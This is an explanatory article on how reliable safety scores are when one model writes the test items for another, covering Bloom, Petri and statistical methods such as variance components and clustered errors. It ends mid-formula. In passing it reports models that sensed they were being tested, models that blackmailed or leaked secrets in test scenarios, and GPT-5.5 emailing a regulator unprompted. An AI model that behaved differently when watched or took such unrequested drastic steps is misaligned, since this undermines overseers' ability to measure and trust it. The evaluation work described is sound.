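# How reliable safety scores are when a model generates the test items

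## What a generated safety evaluation is and what its score estimates

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous request, deceiving the person it works for, or resisting shutdown. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. For years, evaluations usually gave every model the same fixed list of questions written by people. In many newer evaluations, one model writes the test situations, often new ones for each run, and another grades how the tested model behaves.

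Such an evaluation has three roles. The *target* is the model being tested for safety. The *generator* writes the test items and, where an item is a conversation, also plays the user and fakes the results of any software tools the target tries to use. The *judge* reads the finished transcript and scores the target's behaviour. One model can fill more than one role, and some projects split the generator's work between two models. *Petri*, one such tool, calls its generator the auditor. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores now inform judgments about models that millions of people use.

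### One item, from instructions to score

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, carries out a generated safety evaluation in four stages: understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). For example, one behaviour tested in the paper is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, or makes them worse, instead of bringing the user back to reality or pointing to help.

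A researcher first writes a configuration file. For delusional sycophancy, the file contained a definition of the behaviour, two example transcripts of health-related sycophancy, a conversation length of five turns, and the model to use at each stage. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except the target.

In the understanding stage, an agent (a model working through a task in steps) reads the definition and examples, then writes a longer account of how the behaviour comes about and why it matters. The later stages receive this account as context, which keeps them on topic and makes refusals less likely when a task involves writing about misconduct.

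Ideation turns the account into scenarios. At this point, an item describes the situation, the user, the setting, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user arrives) and one way the behaviour might appear. Gupta and colleagues mention a scenario in which a user believes in a telepathic link with a pet.

During the rollout the generator acts this out by writing the actual system prompt and the user's first message, reading the target's answer, and replying in character. It continues until it reaches the maximum number of turns or decides that the behaviour has appeared. The wording of each message after the first therefore depends on the target's last answer. The generator also has some influence over the outcome because it can decide when to stop. In a separate set of 25-turn tests for self-preference, Gupta and colleagues found that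 the generator declared success too early and ended the conversation in 45% of runs.

In the last stage, judgment, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. It also gives secondary scores for things like how realistic the scenario was. A target that encouraged the pet owner to practise telepathy might get an 8, and one that changed the subject might get a 4. Another model, the meta-judge, reads the results for the whole suite and writes a report on it.

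The headline number is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. It is easy to read but doesn't show how far scores are from 7. Suppose one target gets thirty 7s and seventy 6s, and another gets thirty 10s and seventy 1s. Both have an elicitation rate of 30%, but their average scores, which Bloom can also report, are 6.3 and 3.7. The threshold is also a convention that may not match the judge's instructions. Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* documents the current version of Bloom, in which the generator also writes the scoring rubric. The rubric describes scores of 5 to 7 as a single band, so a threshold of 7 would count the 7s in that band but not the 5s and 6s.

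For Bloom's release, Gupta and colleagues used it to test 16 models for four behaviours. They ran three suites of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Rates of delusional sycophancy ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to at least 88% for the worst models.

### Frozen, regenerated and adaptive tests

Bloom is one of several methods that use a generator, and they differ in what stays the same when someone reruns the test.

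The most conservative approach is to generate the items once and then freeze them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) took this approach to study how models support people in distress. A model wrote 30 scenarios for each of seven topics, with instructions that no two in a topic share both occupation and cultural context. Two judge models then screened out scenarios that were implausible, repetitive or leading, and the rest were published with the paper. The generator has no further role after that, and the items work like any hand-written test.

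In its original form, Bloom produces new scenarios from the same configuration file on each run. Anthropic says the new scenarios still measure "the same underlying behavior", which is a strong empirical claim because it implies that whole suites are interchangeable. Researchers who do not want to rely on it can use Bloom's static mode for single-turn tests, which gives every target identical prompts. The current version also saves its scenarios as text files that researchers can edit and keep. In multi-turn tests, however, this fixes only the scenario instructions, and the generator still produces the conversation anew each time.

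Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, adapts most to the target. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit in which the generator plays a user at the start of a manic episode, who wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the generator can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a softer version, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The abandoned branch is removed from the target's context but stays in the generator's, so the generator can use it to keep looking for a framing that works. The judge then scores the transcript on many dimensions, including some for the quality of the audit.

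This persistence suits Petri's purpose of finding out what a model might do at all. Once researchers know which behaviour worries them, they use Bloom to estimate how often it occurs across many scenarios. Bloom therefore leaves out rollback and lets each conversation run to its end. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first and Bloom second. The two tools have since partly merged, as Anthropic built Bloom into Petri's third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. The difference in purpose still matters when reading a score, because a failure that Petri found on the sixth attempt is good evidence that the failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does.

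The word "seed" can be confusing here because it has several meanings. In most of computing, a random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so running the same program with the same number gives the same output. Bloom's seed is the configuration file, and a second run from the same file gives different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues ask anyone who cites a Bloom score to cite the seed configuration with it, for reproducibility. Readers can then reproduce the procedure, but they can't recover the original items unless somebody saved them. In Petri's documentation, a seed is the written instruction for a single scenario, so one seed configuration in the current Bloom yields many seed instructions.

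### Why evaluators generate items

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a model may then do well on a test because it has seen it before. New items avoid this, at least at first, but Gupta and colleagues warn that transcripts from Bloom could themselves enter training data and teach models to recognise its style. Another remedy is to keep the items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* covers a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in July 2026, in which developers submit models for testing on data that they never see. Secrecy keeps the items constant, so scores stay comparable from year to year, but outsiders cannot inspect the items.

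A safety test also becomes less useful once every new model scores zero on it. Such scores are welcome if they reflect good conduct, but the test can no longer rank models or register further improvement. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of whether models can predict their own conduct, had this problem with an existing test of "agentic misalignment", which places a model in simulated company scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing wrong in any of the 480 conversations run for each setting of each model (20 samples in each of 24 conditions). Researchers can ask a generator for harder and more realistic items, but they have no guarantee of getting them. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a rate of zero on two of the four behaviours in Bloom's own suites in 2025.

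Another reason to generate test items is that it takes less work. Among the hand-built tests that Gupta and colleagues list, SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, has 17 environments, and DarkBench has 110 prompts on whether chatbots favor their own maker's products. The Bloom team conceived, refined and generated four benchmarks in a few days. Anthropic claims that Petri lets a researcher test a hypothesis about a model with minutes of hands-on work. Of the three reasons, this one probably affects practice most, because it changes who can run a safety evaluation and how many they run. It also means that perhaps nobody has read most of the items.

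### What 30 out of 100 is an estimate of

Suppose a run of Bloom flags 30 of 100 rollouts. The score of 30% is the exact share flagged in those conversations with a simulated user, but most people want to use it to estimate something larger. Statisticians call the quantity that a score is meant to estimate the *estimand*. A generated evaluation has at least three possible estimands.

The narrowest estimand is the target's flag rate on these 100 items, which is the average over the items of *p(x)*, the probability that a new rollout of item *x* would be flagged. The observed 30% is only an estimate of this average, because the target's replies vary between attempts, as do the generator's lines and sometimes the judge's score. A second run of the same items might produce 27 or 34 flags.

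A wider estimand is the average of *p(x)* over every item the generator could have written from the same seed configuration. Estimating it adds another source of chance, because a different 100 scenarios from the generator might have been easier or harder for the target.

The same distinction exists for ordinary tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, builds a statistical model around it. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The two point estimates are usually similar, but the interval around generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of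 models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Whether one model beats another can therefore depend on which accuracy the evaluator meant, and NIST notes that evaluators often don't make this clear.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) takes the narrower reading. It treats the evaluation set as the whole population of interest, on the grounds that evaluators often build the set in advance and use it that way. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, uses both readings. It reports each system's score as a census of a locked bank of tasks, with no sampling error. When it compares two systems, it treats the bank as one of many that the same process might have produced, and tests whether the difference between the systems could be due to chance in which tasks were produced.

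The narrow reading, in which the score describes only the items tested, can be enough for a frozen set. A developer who wants to know whether last week's training made a model worse on the same 100 scenarios does not need to generalize to a universe of items. The narrow reading is hard to defend when the suite is new on every run. The items will not be used again, so a fact about them alone is of little use, and regenerating suites only makes sense if the score is about the source the items came from.

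The "universe of similar questions" behind a hand-written test is largely imaginary, since nobody can draw another hundred questions from it. A generated test has the advantage that its universe is whatever the generator produces under a given seed configuration, so another run provides another sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning, points out that inferring the expected error from the error on a set of items always requires supporting assumptions, one of which is that the set is large enough. The textbook version also assumes independent items, and Bloom's are not quite independent, because an ideation agent writes scenarios in batches and a diversity setting controls how many are variants of one another. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten base scenarios with four altered copies of each, and treating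 those as 50 separate pieces of evidence leads to overconfidence. Changing the generator or its instructions also changes the universe, and therefore the estimand.

Most readers of a safety report want to know how often the target will misbehave in real use, which is a broader question still. The 30% does not estimate that, even in principle, because the generator is instructed to bring the behaviour out and researchers choose generators that are good at it. *CuBEs* (2026), a study of behavioural tests across cultures, compared seven models for the role of simulated user by how much of the unwanted behaviour each could draw out of a panel of targets, and picked one that came close to the top at the lowest cost. This is a sensible way to choose a probe, but the resulting scenarios bear little resemblance to ordinary use.

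Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) states that absolute scores depend on what proportion of the seed instructions could plausibly elicit a given behaviour. It calls this proportion "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models with each other rather than rely on absolute scores. The release added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. If a target had misbehaved on 30 of the earlier 111 and on none of the new ones, its rate would have dropped from 27% to 17% with no change in the target.

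### Reliable and wrong

In educational and psychological testing, *reliability* is the extent to which a score would recur if one repeated the test, and *validity* is the extent to which the evidence supports what people take the score to mean. Reliability depends on whether repeating the test means reusing the same items or using a new suite, and validity depends on how the score is used, but evaluators often leave these choices unstated. For example, the same score of 30% may be a sound basis for ranking two models but not for predicting harm.

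A score can be reliable and still be wrong. Suppose that in 100 rollouts about delusional beliefs the target endorses the delusion in 10. In another 20 it is warm towards the user and endorses nothing, but the judge mistakes warmth for agreement and gives those a 7 as well. The elicitation rate is 30%. The researchers run two more suites and get 29% and 31%. The score is reliable, but it is three times the true rate. Running the test fifty more times would shrink the error bars without correcting the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes a similar point about coverage, that a benchmark can give the same result every time while missing much of what it should measure.

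The field has been weak on both counts. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring problems in how their makers defined what to measure, chose the tasks and scored them. According to the summary of that review in *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, and 27% used convenience sampling for at least some of their items.

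Generated safety tests may give stable but wrong scores because the target may recognise the test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits. They made Petri's conversations more realistic by having the generator revise each of its moves in response to criticism from a copy of the target. On the same 149 seed instructions, the score for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for the fourth, GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic conversations no longer contained the heavy-handed set-up that provoked them. The revised audits also strayed further from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, but its score still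 fell in the audits that stayed close to them. If realistic conversations are the standard, even a repeatable score from the original audits would have been too low for three of the models and too high for GPT-5.5.

The best evidence for Bloom's validity comes from tests on models with a known defect. Gupta and colleagues used a hidden system prompt to make a Claude model display each of ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They compared elicitation rates with and without the prompt, over three suites of 50 rollouts. Bloom distinguished the prompted model from the unprompted one for nine of the ten quirks. For the object-defending quirk, the rate was near zero without the prompt and about 70% with it. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the unprompted model promoted itself about as much as the prompted one.

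This is a fair but lenient test of whether the score changes when the behaviour does, because the same text was used to instruct the model how to misbehave and to define what Bloom should look for. The test cannot show whether a rate of 30% should have been 10%. That would require knowing the true rate, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge is unknown for most behaviours.

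## Splitting a score's variation into its sources

The error bars on Bloom's published benchmark are standard deviations across three suites, and Gupta and colleagues point out that most are small. Each bar combines several sources of variation. The generator wrote new scenarios for every suite, the conversations went differently, and the judge may have scored similar transcripts differently. An evaluator who wants a steadier score needs to know which source contributes most, because rerunning each item, writing more items, generating more suites and adding judges all cost different amounts.

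The bars also omit any bias in the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 judged every transcript, so if it scores a behaviour too harshly, the rates of all three suites rise together and the spread between them stays the same.

Statisticians separate these influences by writing a score as a sum of effects, one for each source of random variation, and working out how much each effect adds to the uncertainty of the average.

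### The score of one rollout as a sum

Give a rollout the value 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if it does not. Then:

value = overall rate + suite effect + item effect + repetition effect + judge effect

The overall rate is the average over every suite, item, repetition and judge that the evaluator would accept as a fair test, for example 0.30. Each effect is a departure from that rate and averages zero in the long run. If the generator writes an unusually provocative suite, all its rollouts share a suite effect of, say, +0.05. The item effect is how much more or less often one scenario makes the target fail than the rest of its suite does. The repetition effect comes from whatever changes when the same item runs again, such as the target's wording, the generator's replies and any inconsistency in the judge's scoring. The judge effect is how much harsher or more lenient a particular judge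 is than average.

It is easiest to work with variances, which are squared standard deviations. The variances of independent effects add up, and averaging *k* independent draws of an effect divides its variance by *k*. The variance of the average score therefore depends on how many separate draws of each effect went into it. With *S* suites, *I* items in each suite, *R* repetitions of each item, and *J* judges that all read every transcript, the average contains *S* suite effects, *S × I* item effects, *S × I × R* repetition effects and *J* judge effects. This gives:

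variance of the average = V(suite)/S + V(item)/(S × I) + V(repetition)/(S × I × R) + V(judge)/J

Each V is a variance component, and the square root of the total is the standard error of the score. The table lists what reduces each term.

| Source | More repetitions | More items per suite | More suites | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | no | no | yes | no |
| Item | no | yes | yes | no |
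| Repetition | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge | no | no | no | yes |

Running each item more than once reduces only one of the four terms, and how much that helps depends on the target. If 30 of 100 items always make the target fail and the other 70 never do, all the variation lies between items, and running each one again adds no information. If every item makes it fail 30% of the time, running ten items ten times is as good as running a hundred items once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case between these extremes, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

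Lowering the target's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, does not get around this. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, dropping the temperature to zero makes each question's probability of a correct answer exactly 0 or 1. This removes the repetition variance but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same.

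Repeating each item helps more when the evaluator compares two targets on the same items. Hard items tend to be hard for both targets, so subtracting one score from the other on each item cancels much of the item effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, the noise between repeated answers to the same question usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing the questions and averaging over several answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Bloom's benchmark could not pair items this way because each target had its own suites.

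Judges complicate comparisons in another way. A judge that is equally harsh to every target shifts all the scores by the same amount. That matters for a comparison with a fixed threshold, but not for a ranking. A judge that is harsh to some targets and lenient to others can change the ranking too. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adds a term for this interaction, and its variance is divided only by the number of judges. With a single judge, therefore, the reliability of a ranking has a ceiling:

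highest possible reliability = V(target)/(V(target) + V(target × judge))

Reliability here is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between targets. Adding items increases a benchmark's reliability only up to a limit, which depends on the judges as well as the items. For the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with one group of judges and 0.80 with another.

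More data can therefore make an interval less trustworthy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested ordinary 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. One judge model with one wording of its instructions scored the matches in place of the voters. The intervals were supposed to contain the average result across three judges and five wordings. They did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's result.

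### The same 300 rollouts, arranged two ways

An invented example shows how large a suite effect can be. A target has an overall elicitation rate of 30%, and its rate varies across many suites with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each suite has 100 rollouts, each with a different item. If the rollouts were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 points. Those 4.6 points include both item and repetition effects, because each item runs once. Isolating the suite effect requires subtracting variances rather than standard deviations. The difference is 64 − 21 = 43, so the suite effect has a standard deviation of √43, or about 6.6 points.

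Suppose an evaluator runs three suites, with 300 rollouts in total, and the suite scores average 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average is 8/√3, or 4.6 points. Because the evaluator estimated the standard deviation from only three scores, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes the true standard deviation is known. The interval is therefore 30% ± 20 points, whereas treating the 300 rollouts as independent would have given about ±5 points.

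The evaluator could instead generate ten suites of 30. Each suite's score is noisier, because chance contributes 8.4 points of spread over 30 rollouts, and the suite effect raises the total to 10.6 points. But the average now covers ten suite effects, so its standard error is 10.6/√10, or 3.4 points. With nine degrees of freedom the multiplier falls to 2.26, and the interval is about ±8. The numbers of scenarios and conversations don't change, so the only extra work is starting the generator ten times. This assumes that the suite effect is as large in a suite of 30 as in a suite of 100, which an evaluator would have to check.

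Most of the improvement comes from estimating the spread more precisely. If the evaluator had known the true spread, the intervals would have been about ±9 for three suites and ±7 for ten. Three suites give a very poor estimate of how much suites vary. If suite scores follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 8 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 4 to 50. The lower end is below the 4.6 points that chance alone would produce, so the evaluator cannot tell from three suites whether a suite effect exists.

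This makes Bloom's small error bars less reassuring. Any one of them could be small by luck, although small bars across dozens of model-behaviour pairs are better evidence than a single one. Comparisons between targets are also less certain than the bars suggest. If two targets each had three suites with a spread of 8 points, their rates would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

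### Effective sample size

Rollouts that share a suite effect resemble each other a little, so each new one adds less information than an independent rollout would. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that members of a group have in common. For *n* rollouts in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the invented example, the variance of a single rollout is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the suite contributes 0.0043 of it, so ρ is about 0.02. Although a correlation that small would be hard to notice between two rollouts, it makes the divisor about 3 in suites of 100, so 300 rollouts carry as much information as about 100 independent ones. In suites of 30, 300 rollouts carry as much information as about 190 independent ones.

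The formula also applies to Bloom's diversity setting of 0.2, where 50 items consist of 10 base scenarios in five versions each, so *m* is 5. The suite would be equivalent to 50 independent items if results for versions of the same scenario were no more alike than results for any other two items, and to 10 if they were always identical. A correlation of 0.2 between versions gives about 28 independent items, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 17.

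Gupta and colleagues ran such a suite and plotted how much the scores varied among versions of the same scenario. Some base scenarios produced the behaviour in nearly every version and others in almost none, while scenarios with middling average scores varied more between versions. This suggests that ρ is well above zero and that the suite is worth far fewer than 50 independent items. All 50 items also share any suite-wide effect, which reduces the number further.

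### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators do not have to know ρ to correct for grouping. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster:

clustered SE = √(ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all such pairs, of (score of one − average) × (score of the other − average))

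The sum counts each pair in both orders. If related items tend to lie on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations is usually positive and the standard error grows. If items are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

Miller computed the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the effective sample size was only about a ninth of the number of questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

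The correction assumes that there are many clusters and that they are independent of each other. Reading tests have hundreds of passages, but a generated evaluation may have only three suites. In the invented example, with three suites of 100 items, the clustered formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives ±7 points, when the correct interval is ±20. Intervals computed that way would contain the true rate only about 75% of the time with three suites, and about 90% of the time with ten. Averaging each suite first and using the t multiplier for the number of suites, as above, mostly corrects this, but makes the interval very wide.

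### Fifteen groups of a hundred audits

An audit with Petri shows how grouping affects a real result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict from training data alone whether it would make a model misbehave, and then to remove the harmful examples before training. They prepared four versions of a set of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset: the full set, one with half the examples removed at random, one without the examples a classifier flagged, and one without those a classifier flagged with the help of their forecasts. They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and audited the four copies and the original with Petri, using GPT-5.5 as both generator and judge.

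Each audit campaign covered 15 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, with 100 seed instructions for each, which gave 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns. The judge rated how concerning the target's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82. The copy trained on the complete data scored 0.13 higher, the copy trained on a random half 0.21 higher, and the copy trained on data filtered with the forecasts 0.09 higher.

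The error bars in the main result treated the 1,500 conversations as independent. But conversations about the same kind of failure tended to have similar scores, so Chen and colleagues recomputed them with a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws 15 kinds of failure at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference each time to see how much it varies. The new error bars were 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and those for all four differences from the original model included zero. For the copy trained on the forecast-filtered data, they ran from −0.20 to +0.40.

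Working backwards through the effective-sample formula shows that the 1,500 conversations gave as much information as about 140 to 220 independent ones, and that ρ was between 0.06 and 0.10. A hundred more seed instructions for each kind of failure would have helped very little.

Comparisons between the trained copies were somewhat more reliable because all the copies were tested with the same seed instructions. The copy trained on forecast-filtered data scored 0.12 lower than the copy trained on a random half, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01. This is the only difference Chen and colleagues claim, and even it is marginal, because a cluster bootstrap, like the clustered formula, makes intervals too narrow when there are few groups. With 15 groups they are roughly 12% too narrow, and correcting for that would move the upper end of this interval to about zero.

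The narrower bars would suit a developer who cares only about these 15 kinds of failure. The wider bars suit a claim about misbehaviour in general, of which the 15 are only examples. Neither set accounts for the randomness of training, because Chen and colleagues trained only one copy on each version of the data. A second copy trained on the same data might have scored differently, and one copy is not enough to estimate by how much.

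### Generalizability theory

Educational testers have long had to choose between a fixed list and a sample. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 for tests such as those in which several raters grade several essays by each student. In this theory, raters, essays and occasions are separate *facets* of the measurement. Testers use it to estimate how far a score would carry over to other raters, essays and occasions they consider equally acceptable.

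In the first of the method's two stages, a generalizability study (G-study), the researcher runs a pilot with at least two levels of every facet and estimates the variance components. For a generated evaluation, the pilot could use several suites, several repetitions of each item and several judges for each transcript. The differences between repetitions of one item give V(repetition). The differences between item averages contain V(item) plus a known fraction of V(repetition), so subtracting that fraction gives V(item). The same subtraction with suite averages gives V(suite), as in the calculation that turned 8 and 4.6 points into 6.6. The judge component takes comparatively little work to estimate, because new judges can read old transcripts.

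In a decision study, or D-study, the researcher puts the estimated components into the variance formula to calculate how precise the score would be with different numbers of suites, items, repetitions and judges. The best design is the cheapest one that is precise enough for the decision.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates both stages on simulated data, in which three models grade 120 requests by learners of English five times with each of four wordings of the grading instructions. Repeated grades from one model with one wording agree closely, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74. Five repetitions raise it to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two wordings raise it to 0.88 at a lower cost. The simulation shows that agreement between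 repetitions does not measure how much grades vary between models or wordings. Because these variances were built into the data, the results are not evidence that real graders behave this way.

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, using 36 of its prompts and the answers of four targets. Judges were the largest source of variation. Messing then compared 360 designs without running them. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

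The advice was different for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key and no judge. The questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and asking each one three times instead of asking more questions made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as under the design that Messing's method recommended. No single design suits both cases, so evaluators need to run their own pilot. In the safety test, Messing treated each prompt and answer as one fixed item and repeated only the judge's reading. For generated evaluations, the result therefore cannot show how much a new conversation or a new suite would have changed the score.

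Anand ran every combination of target, item and judge three times, because ordinary noise cannot be separated from the interaction between the three with only one run each. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the score will be used to rank targets or to check them against a threshold, such as a rule that a model must stay under 10%. Only effects that favour some targets over others can distort a ranking. Threshold decisions are also affected by anything that moves all scores together, including a harsh judge or a provocative suite. Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient for each use, and the one for thresholds is never higher than the one for ranking. In Kishore's example, the coefficients for a single grade are 0.67 for thresholds and 0.74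 for ranking.

An evaluator can also treat a facet as fixed, making no claim beyond the levels actually used. If Claude Opus 4.1 will judge every future run, V(judge) drops out of the formula and the interval narrows. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three models as fixed raises the reliability of the best single-run design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the score then describes only ratings from those particular judges.

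Generalizability theory cannot make a variance estimate precise when a source of variation has only a few levels. Kishore estimated the variance between models as 0.077 from three models, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. The estimate for the four wordings was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 1.0. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write, but capable judge models are scarcer.

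### The mixed models of NIST AI 800-3

More elaborate statistical models estimate all the components at once. In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues apply generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In a GLMM, the probability of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. These combine on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. The difficulties are random effects, usually drawn from a bell curve, and the estimated width of that curve shows how much the questions vary in difficulty.

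In the report, only variation from repetition counts as error for benchmark accuracy, while V(item) also counts for generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, includes both, so it is too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST finds it valid for generalized accuracy but less precise than it could be. Running more trials per question narrows the interval, and a well-specified GLMM narrows it further.

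The size of each component can help an evaluator decide whether to write more items or repeat existing ones. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator with more money to spend should therefore write more table problems, whereas running the existing problems more times would be more useful for the logic task.

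A GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions, such as the assumption that question difficulties follow the chosen curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. A more serious problem for generated tests is that a model with effects only for questions treats the questions as separate draws from one universe. If the generator wrote them all in one run, they share a suite effect that such a model cannot detect, and the interval for generalized accuracy will be too narrow.

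An evaluator can add a suite effect, but three suites are too few to estimate it well. In the invented example, about 28% of the time, three suites of 100 would by chance differ less than independent sampling predicts. The fitted suite variance would then typically be zero, and the software would report an interval of about ±5 points, as if the suites had no effect.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a framework called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) that deals with small samples differently. It also uses models with nested levels, such as repetitions within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, but its models are Bayesian. The analyst first states a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and then uses the data to update it.

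The nested levels allow partial pooling. If a subdomain has only a few results, the statistical model moves its estimate a long way towards the average of related subdomains. If it has plenty, the estimate hardly moves. This also stops the largest group from dominating the overall score. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its success rates as 47% and 84%. A simple average over all questions would be about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate is midway between the two domains' rates.

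Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their example of scarce data is GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks, which they ran ten times per model. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own probability of success. It fitted the data better than a model that doesn't let the probability vary by task. Safety scenarios that almost always or almost never elicit a behaviour would need the same kind of model.

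Partial pooling works well when there are many groups with few results each, as in GAIA. A generated evaluation with only three suites of 100 provides little information about how much suites differ, so the answer depends heavily on the prior.

That influence is strong in the coding and reasoning example, which has only two domains. Its prior for the spread between domains puts 95% probability on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two estimated success rates are about 1.8 apart on that scale, so the prior gave far too little probability to large differences between domains, and data from two domains can correct this only slightly. The suite effect of 6.6 points in the invented example is about 0.3 in log-odds. If an analyst used the same prior for suites, it would give a spread at least that large a probability of about 0.2%. The interval for the overall rate would probably be too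 narrow, and a reader could not tell this from the output without checking the prior.

An evaluator that has run dozens of suites on earlier targets, with the same generator and seed configuration, already knows roughly how much scores vary between suites and can use that as a prior. Three suites of 100 items would then give an interval of about ±9 points instead of ±20, as long as the new target's scores vary between suites about as much as the earlier targets' scores did.

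## Repeating the same scenario on the same model

V(repetition) is the easiest of the variance components to observe. An evaluator runs one item on one target several times without changing anything and counts how often the verdict differs. Many safety tests run each item only once, so their results can't be used to estimate V(repetition).

### What temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate token a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

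probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*

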